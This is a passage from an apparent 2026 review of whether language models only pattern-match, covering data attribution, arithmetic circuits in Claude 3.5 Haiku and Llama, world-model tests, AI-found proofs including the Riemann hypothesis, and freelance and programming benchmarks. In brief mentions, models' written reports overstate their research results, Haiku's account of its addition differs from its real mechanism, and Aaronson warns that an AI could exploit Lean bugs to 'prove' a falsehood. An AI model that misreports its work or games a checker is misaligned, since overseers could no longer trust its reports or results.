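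If an answer doesn't appear in the top 500 documents, that is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The contrast Ruis and colleagues found between factual and mathematical questions is more reliable, because they applied the same method to both. It would be misleading only if the method missed relevant documents much more often for mathematics than for facts.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses fictitious facts and arbitrary rules, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them. Even so, tracing became less accurate when documents repeated one another or when distracting documents were present. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model to make its own answer more likely, and then less likely, and measure how well the model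 predicts each training document afterwards. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out the risk that, with so many methods available, someone could choose the one that supports a conclusion they favour.

Ruis and colleagues found shared influence only between questions of the same mathematical type. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) reports a wider effect in later training, where difficult mathematics problems and easy programming problems improved reasoning in both fields. Researchers can also choose the training data instead of tracing its influence afterwards. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), models first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms became better at particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning. These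 sequences contain no facts about the world, so the models must have learned something more general than facts.

### How language models add 36 and 59

Researchers can know that a document about slopes influenced an answer without knowing what the model learned from it. To find out, they look for circuits, which are groups of parts inside a network that together perform a task. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) combines the two approaches. It traces parts of a network to training examples, then changes the training data to test whether those examples helped form those parts.

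In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's individual neurons were hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million features. A feature is an internal signal that is active only for certain inputs, such as numbers ending in 9. They traced which features activated which others, then tested these connections by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

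When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses at least two paths at once. One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the exact last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

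The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but the researchers found no carrying in the circuit. Haiku had learned from human text how to explain addition, but training had produced a different method for doing the sum.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that contained no sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. A template for questions like "36 + 59 =" couldn't explain this, because the model was using the same rule in a different setting.

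*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found similar rules in four open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, then replaced some of its internal values with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed a lot, that part of the network mattered. In the smaller Llama model, the circuit they found accounted for 96% of performance by their measure. Within that circuit, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough to calculate the answers.

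Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely as the answer. Since 226 − 68 = 158, it contributes a little to the right answer, and other neurons contribute the rest. Accuracy on the problems a rule applied to was about 95%, and switching off all the neurons for that rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still made the right answer more likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Wrong answers came mainly from rules that didn't make the right number likely enough, rather than from a shortage of rules.

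Both studies describe one-pass addition as a collection of local rules, something between verbatim recall and a general procedure. In both, the models answered without writing out any working. The Llama models also read each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so they couldn't easily line up the digits in columns. Nikankin and colleagues say models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

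Kantamneni and Tegmark describe something closer to a single rule in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add by combining positions on it, a method they call the Clock algorithm. On a clock face with ten positions 36 degrees apart, for example, the digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. Adding angles this way gives the last digit of any sum without a stored table. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that an earlier finding of this kind described only part of a more complex mechanism.

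The disagreement is partly about what "algorithm" means. A schoolchild also knows by heart that 6 + 9 makes 15, and uses the carrying rule to add longer numbers. Haiku's two paths could count as an algorithm for two-digit sums if the word means any fixed set of rules that gives correct answers over a stated range, but not if the rules must work for numbers of any length. The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers first stated the range and then tested the model outside it.

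Transformers can learn stricter methods. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) trained one only to add and fully verified its method. It then put this model inside a larger untrained network and trained the combination on addition and subtraction. The larger network reused much of the addition circuit for both. Training on general text does less to encourage such a method, since exact addition of long numbers does little to improve a model's predictions.

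### Planned rhymes and board positions

Haiku also takes intermediate steps in verbal problems. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. A stored association linking Dallas directly to Austin couldn't have produced that answer, although the researchers found that the network has one too.

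To look for planning, the researchers had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for a word they chose, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

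A model that writes one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method doesn't always detect it. Overall, their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among its successes. Those examples show that Haiku has these mechanisms, but not how often it uses them.

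Evidence for a world model often comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the transformer's internal values. When they altered those values to represent a different position, the transformer's predictions changed to match. This is good evidence that a model can build a useful representation of something its training data never show directly. It counts against Bender and Koller's premise that nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it.

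A later analysis, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that Othello-GPT predicts legal moves using many heuristics. This is compatible with the finding that the model keeps track of the board, because a collection of local rules can do that too. Generalisation depends on whether the model can use its representation of the board for tasks other than the one it was trained on.

### A test with new tasks

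Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by seeing how models learn from small amounts of new data. Two different sequences of Othello moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model on a few labelled sequences, and looked at its predictions for others. They repeated this with many sets of labels and calculated two scores:

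respect for the state = how often sequences with the same board get the same prediction

distinction between states = 1 − how often sequences with different boards get the same prediction

A model that always predicts 0 scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so a good world model needs high scores on both. The Othello models showed only a weak tendency to treat move sequences that led to the same board alike. They tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, which is enough to predict legal moves, the only task they were trained on.

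The same researchers ran the orbit experiment in which a transformer predicted planets' positions accurately but implied a false law of gravity. After the transformer had learned to predict orbits, even in solar systems it hadn't seen, they trained it further on a small number of correct forces. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should then have predicted the other forces easily, but this one did not.

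In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of this failure on how the transformer received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens started with random internal representations, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, the best simple map from its representations to positions explained only 86% of the variation. Gravity depends on distance, which a model can't calculate reliably if its representation of position is distorted.

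Liu, Sanborn and colleagues made three changes. They gave the model continuous coordinates instead of tokens, and added noise to the positions in training so that it would cope better with its own small errors. They also limited how many earlier positions it could see. With a long history, the model fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did. With a very short one, it represented forces, as Newton's theory does. The reason is visible in the approximate equation of motion for a short time step Δt:

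next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given only two positions needs the acceleration, which comes from the force, to predict the third, but it can continue the curve without using the force if it is given half an orbit.

These results show that transformers can learn a Newtonian representation from orbits, so the original model's failure wasn't due to a limit of the architecture. But the researchers already knew the law they were looking for, including that it depends only on the recent past. Their changes don't explicitly include gravity, but they rule out the easier solution. Someone trying to discover an unknown law wouldn't know which restrictions to impose.

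### Separating recall from reasoning inside a network

Researchers could settle many arguments about pattern-matching if they could tell from a model's internal activity whether it was recalling an answer or working it out. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that mathematical reasoning depends heavily on a few layers, while factual recall does not. The same layers remained important after later training. This fits the view that later training mostly strengthens what pretraining produced, but a layer can stay important even if what it computes changes.

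At each layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. In 2025, Yihuai Hong and colleagues reported that a single direction in this space separates questions that need reasoning from those that need recall. Some developers have since used such a direction, fixed in advance, to guide reinforcement learning.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, a study from August, tests whether the direction stays the same during training. Shaheen Nabi, an independent researcher, took 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of roughly similar length, and recorded how Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, represented each one. The direction at each layer is

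d = average representation of the mathematics problems − average representation of the trivia questions

A question's score is its position along d. At the best layer, the score identified the type of question correctly 99.75% of the time. Nabi then compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The new version separated the two groups with 99.5% accuracy, but along a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Unrelated directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions would almost always have a cosine close to 0, so some of the original direction remained. Still, a detector built before reinforcement learning may not work properly afterwards.

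The direction may also have little to do with reasoning. A program that only counted words told the two groups apart with 96% accuracy, because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary. Nabi acknowledges this and makes no claim about cause, since the study didn't alter the direction to see whether the model's answers changed.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, avoid relying on question types by controlling how strongly training encourages recall. They trained otherwise identical copies of a model with different values of α between 0 and 1:

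loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss exaggerates the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens, which pushes the model towards near-certain predictions on its training text. For each of five tests, the researchers put 50 questions with their answers into the training data and kept 950 out. As α rose, accuracy on the included questions rose in all six models. Averaged over the tests, raising α from 0 to 1 added about 10 points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. Accuracy on the excluded questions hardly changed.

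Recall can therefore increase without any gain or loss in generalisation, at least in these fairly old models. This supports measuring the two separately, as contamination studies do, but it doesn't support treating them as separate parts of the network. Ordinary training produces some recall even at α = 0, and a single answer can involve both recall and generalisation. For example, Haiku appears to recall that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and then combine this with an estimate to get 95.

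## Mathematical and scientific discoveries made with AI

A language model that proves a theorem nobody had proved before can't have copied the whole proof from its training text. But novelty alone rules out little beyond verbatim recall. A pocket calculator can give a new and correct answer by adding two long numbers that nobody has ever added. A discovery is better evidence against mere pattern-matching if experts had wanted it for years and failed to find it. It also has to be new, and people don't always check this before they announce it.

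### Erdős problems that already had answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. In early 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved (Quanta Magazine, 2026). On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" one of them by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. He offered this as an example of skill at literature search, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Another post reported ten more problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

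Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", eWeek reports. On his site, "open" meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published ones. Weil deleted his post. The search was useful, since old papers can be hard to find, but it was retrieval, which is what sceptics say language models do. The same mistake is much less likely with a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would not overlook a published proof.

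### The mathematical results of 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best arrangements look roughly like square grids. The model found a disproof, which people then examined. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that this time OpenAI published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive".

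The human share was harder to determine in September, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof, written in Lean, shows that it does not. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had published progress he made on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They built on a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* describes a heated dispute about how much of the credit belongs to people.

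In October OpenAI released more results, and Huiberts (2026) counts 372 of them spread over 719 documents. In *This is normal bad work*, she complains of poor attribution and errors serious enough to require retraction. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem should at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Without that information, an outsider can't tell how much of a proof a model took from the literature. The proofs that Lean has checked are correct, so the complaint about errors doesn't apply to them. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs in the release and confirming that they were consistent, without understanding any of them.

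An internal Anthropic model refuted two assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow essentially as n² for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and had used this to argue that many other problems are hard too. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (5 October 2026). Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that the model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method would save about 1% of the time on a list of a million numbers,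 and it would halve the time only if the length of the list were a 377-digit number.

On 4 December, six papers from OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal model did the work and that Lean has checked the main result. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched point by point with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing, but every such match has creases somewhere. John Milnor had found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody knew whether any existed in four.

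The results on unit distances, 3SUM and shortest routes contradicted what most experts thought likely, and therefore most of the relevant training text. A model that always favoured the most familiar answer would have repeated the accepted view. But this doesn't show how the models found the proofs, and a long search that tests many candidates could also overturn a common belief.

Companies also choose which results to announce, and a list of successes omits the problems a model failed to solve. The First Proof test avoids this selection by using a fixed set of ten unpublished research problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June that the best model scored 6 out of 10. Models have improved since then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that selection can't explain the case of the Riemann hypothesis, because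 people had named it for decades as a warning sign of powerful AI. He is right that nobody picked it afterwards for being easy.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding these probabilities for the numbers up to a million gives a prediction of about 78,627 primes. The actual count is 78,498, a difference of 129. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, and the square root of a million is 1,000.

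The formal statement concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers s. Under the hypothesis, ζ(s) is zero only where s has real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. Each zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows roughly as n^β. AI had proved earlier in the autumn that the real parts of these zeros are all within 3/8 of 1/2, which limits the error to about n^(7/8). For n = 10^24, that limit is about 10^21, while the hypothesis gives about 10^12.

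Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November 2026 and said that he had found it with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, divides the argument (2026) into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns sums over the primes such as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y, summed over n ≤ y

Here Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size. For any small ε, the proof constructs combinations of such sums that stay below y^(1/2 + 9ε) over arbitrarily late stretches of numbers. A zero with real part above 1/2 would produce an oscillation that eventually exceeded this bound, so no such zero exists. Zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of 1/2, so none has a smaller real part either.

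Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

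Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had warned on the day of the announcement that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit bugs in Lean to "prove" something false. He still expected the proof to stand, since none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction, while several without them had. The proof is correct, and two of the communities' checkers address his worry because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy that could not execute malicious code.

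Many people repeated Alpöge's wrong claim that the proof came to over 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Three days after making the claim, he said it was a joke, according to *C'était une blague* (Imperatrice, 2026), and admitted that his code was full of rubbish. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages but cites no source. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. It passed all the checks listed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

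Nobody has found a source that Claude could have copied. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had spent more than a decade on a separate attempt, but he released his 940-page manuscript only after Alpöge's announcement and says it is far from ready.

### How much Alpöge contributed

Gary Marcus (2026) replied on 22 November in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He called the result truly amazing but objected to the common belief that AI had produced it alone. He argued that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that a system with general intelligence wouldn't have needed that guidance.

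By Levent Alpöge's own account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he and Claude both contributed a large share of the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem. From then on, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument needed long chains of theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum of length X, or a million lifts if X is a trillion. Alpöge thought this detail alone would astonish other mathematicians. He also said he had little mastery of some of the theory involved, so he can't have dictated that part of the proof.

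The collaboration had lasted for months, but the timeline of the proof itself covers only 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. It starts with a related result that OpenAI had announced. The human and machine contributions are hard to separate even in principle, because Alpöge was guiding one company's model partly with ideas from another company's model.

In an August experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and its staff offered little more than encouragement, such as telling it to "keep going", according to Scientific American. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other Claude agents to vet its approaches. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but as a by-product it improved a result on how many of the zeta function's zeros have real part 1/2. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the work, and that Claude and another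 employee produced a Lean version of it. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to get from such approaches to a proof of the full hypothesis.

This supports Marcus's view that guidance mattered, at least with the model Anthropic used in August. Nobody has published a test of whether the model behind the November proof could have found it without Alpöge. Marcus has a good argument against the claim that the proof shows AGI has arrived, but it is much weaker support for the claim that language models only match patterns, because Claude found new mathematics with little help in August and went beyond its guide's expertise in November.

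### Lean, Deep Blue and the parrots

Marcus also points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on resources that other fields lack. Hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, wrote Mathlib's two million lines, and Lean checks definitively whether each step of a proof is valid. He thinks these resources explain why AI has advanced further in mathematics than in biology, business or robotics, as he says he predicted in 2024.

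He is right that Lean and Mathlib made the result much easier to reach and to trust, though human mathematicians also depend on libraries of earlier results. A proof checker only rejects invalid steps, so Claude still had to come up with valid ones. Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis but no proof of it.

Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he calls brute force that didn't generalise to much else. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster had used the same comparison in September for Navier–Stokes, but to mean a turning point. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers to compare the proof to Move 37, a surprising move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Deep Blue is a poor match in one respect, because it could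 only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about law. Marcus's point about transfer still holds, because a model may work in many fields and make discoveries only in those with a reliable checker.

Aaronson's title refers to Bender and colleagues' phrase "stochastic parrots" as a joke at the sceptics' expense, and he had to add a note after readers took it literally. The joke is fair if it answers the claim that language models only repeat text or fill in stored templates, which the proof refutes. Bender and Koller originally claimed that a model trained on form alone can't learn meaning. A Lean proof can't refute that, because Lean only checks whether symbols follow formal rules, not what they mean. But if a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis without grasping meaning, then failing to grasp it doesn't limit the system much in mathematics.

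### Proofs that people don't understand

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that the proof gives people no understanding. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true and could explain them to others. A reader could check the proof without trusting anyone. They accept that a formal proof can establish certainty more directly, but they think the large number of formal proofs produced by AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, says of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

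This is a serious complaint about the result's value to mathematicians, but it has little bearing on how the model works. A proof can be unreadable because its author understood nothing or wrote carelessly, or because its readers don't yet know the relevant theory. Alpöge says he was careless, and the rewritten version suggests that much of the length was unnecessary. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to go through more cases than people could check by hand. Their proof drew a similar complaint for that reason, but nobody took it as evidence about their intelligence.

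People can also come to understand a proof after a machine has found it. Human experts have already worked through the weaker result on the zeros from the autumn, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page draft guide to the full proof within two days, with the help of three AI systems. The guide is far from complete, since it reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. Aaronson expects mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

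### Discoveries that no program can check

Most of science has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In early October, nobody yet knew what the system did, and biologists would have to do experiments to find out.

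The finding's novelty is also disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

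If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same system independently. This often happens in science when everyone has access to the data and the search methods, so the result would show that Claude can do good work with known methods, but not that it made an unusual leap. If information leaked from the conversations, the case resembles the Erdős episode, except that outsiders can't look up the source. Researchers could avoid such disputes by choosing a discovery in advance and making sure the model hasn't seen it.

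The research group Epoch AI did this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a method for training AI, and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. It measured success as

share of the human gain = (AI's result − starting result) / (human result − starting result)

After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement produced by the human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, 15% of that improvement would mean a score of 51.5. The two models' written reports overstated their results. Two newer models that already had information about the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

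This experiment weakens the simple division between checkable and uncheckable fields. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, and the effect of a training method can be tested. But each test takes a training run, which costs money and may give a noisy result, whereas Lean can check a step cheaply and with certainty. A budget that covers 650 failed ideas in mathematics may cover only a few in AI research. The experiment also covers only one method, which human researchers had published because it worked. A fairer comparison would be to give people the same starting point and budget and see how many find something as good.

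*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested judgement as well as invention. The researchers gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the agents failed at the part of the work that no automatic check could score, as Marcus would expect. In physics, Chandra and colleagues reported a similar weakness in choosing which problems are worth solving.

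### Recombination and discovery

The claim that language models only recombine known mathematics does not distinguish them from human mathematicians unless it specifies what they recombine and how they choose. A sceptic can make this claim while accepting all of the 2026 proofs, but in one sense every proof recombines known mathematics. The theorems that Alpöge and Claude proved depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirms, and every step of their proofs applies a fixed rule. The same would be true of a formal version of almost anything a human mathematician has proved.

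The hard part of a proof is usually choosing which known techniques to combine. If a field has a thousand techniques and a proof needs ten of them in the right order, there are 10^30 possible sequences. At a billion sequences per second, trying them all would take about 30 trillion years. Finding one that works is a discovery, even if all ten techniques were already in textbooks. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in the 1990s, is no less admired for drawing heavily on existing theories of elliptic curves, modular forms and Galois representations.

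The Riemann proof seems to be similar. Alpöge says it descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the problem, in which certain functions take the place of whole numbers. It combines this argument with theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory. Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new technique or concept in the proof. Alpöge says that it contains new ideas but that he doesn't yet understand the whole argument, and nobody can settle the question until mathematicians do.

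Uzunoglu and colleagues define a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data, so all of the year's new theorems count. Zahavy reserves the word "jump" for new axioms, and none of the theorems meets that standard, because each answers an existing question within accepted mathematics. Inventing a concept that changes which questions people ask, as Galois did with groups, falls between these two standards. Gangloff suspected that current AI is good at finding new objects but poor at inventing new types of object. The exotic spheres and the better arrangements of points fit the first half of this well, because mathematicians had defined both kinds of object long before a model found examples.

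The second half remains mostly untested, because the best-known results of 2026 solved problems that people had set. The August result on the zeta function is a partial exception, since Claude found it while failing at the task it had been given. But it improved a known kind of result and didn't introduce a new kind of question. To test concept formation, researchers could let a system choose its own definitions and problems, then check whether mathematicians who didn't know where these came from found them worth using.

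## How the systems perform at work and whether they learn from it

Most paid work requires no new concepts, so a system could fail every test of invention and still do an accountant's or a designer's job. Sceptics therefore also point to the labour market. They argue that if AI were close to the full range of human abilities, companies would already be replacing skilled workers on a large scale. This argument assumes that employers would adopt such a system quickly. Researchers can test whether AI is capable of skilled work without relying on that assumption, by giving it real work and judging the results.

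### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), introduced a test of AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements, data analyses and web apps. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of human work, or about 25 hours each. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, gives a median price of $200 and a median time of around 11.5 hours, which is lower than the average because a few projects are much longer.

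In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six). By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gain probably came from the newer agents' set-up, which included a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until one passed or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, against $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

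The test still needs human judges. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, but the automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its three-dimensional model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the three-dimensional model in the right software to notice this, and current agents are bad at operating such software.

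The test doesn't involve employers, so their slowness to change can't explain why Fable 5 failed the other 84% of projects. Nor can a lack of memory between jobs, since each project starts with a complete brief and ends on delivery. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the time horizon, which summarises a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, fits this kind of work poorly.

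A much higher score wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas many jobs are neither. But the best score rose sixfold in less than a year, and companies have released stronger models since July, so the best score in December is probably higher than 15.8%.

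### Programmers with and without AI

A system that can't do a whole job may still save people time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence.

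The follow-up found some sign of a benefit. METR (2026) collected data on over 800 tasks by 57 programmers, starting in August 2025. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, which METR attributes partly to a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks.

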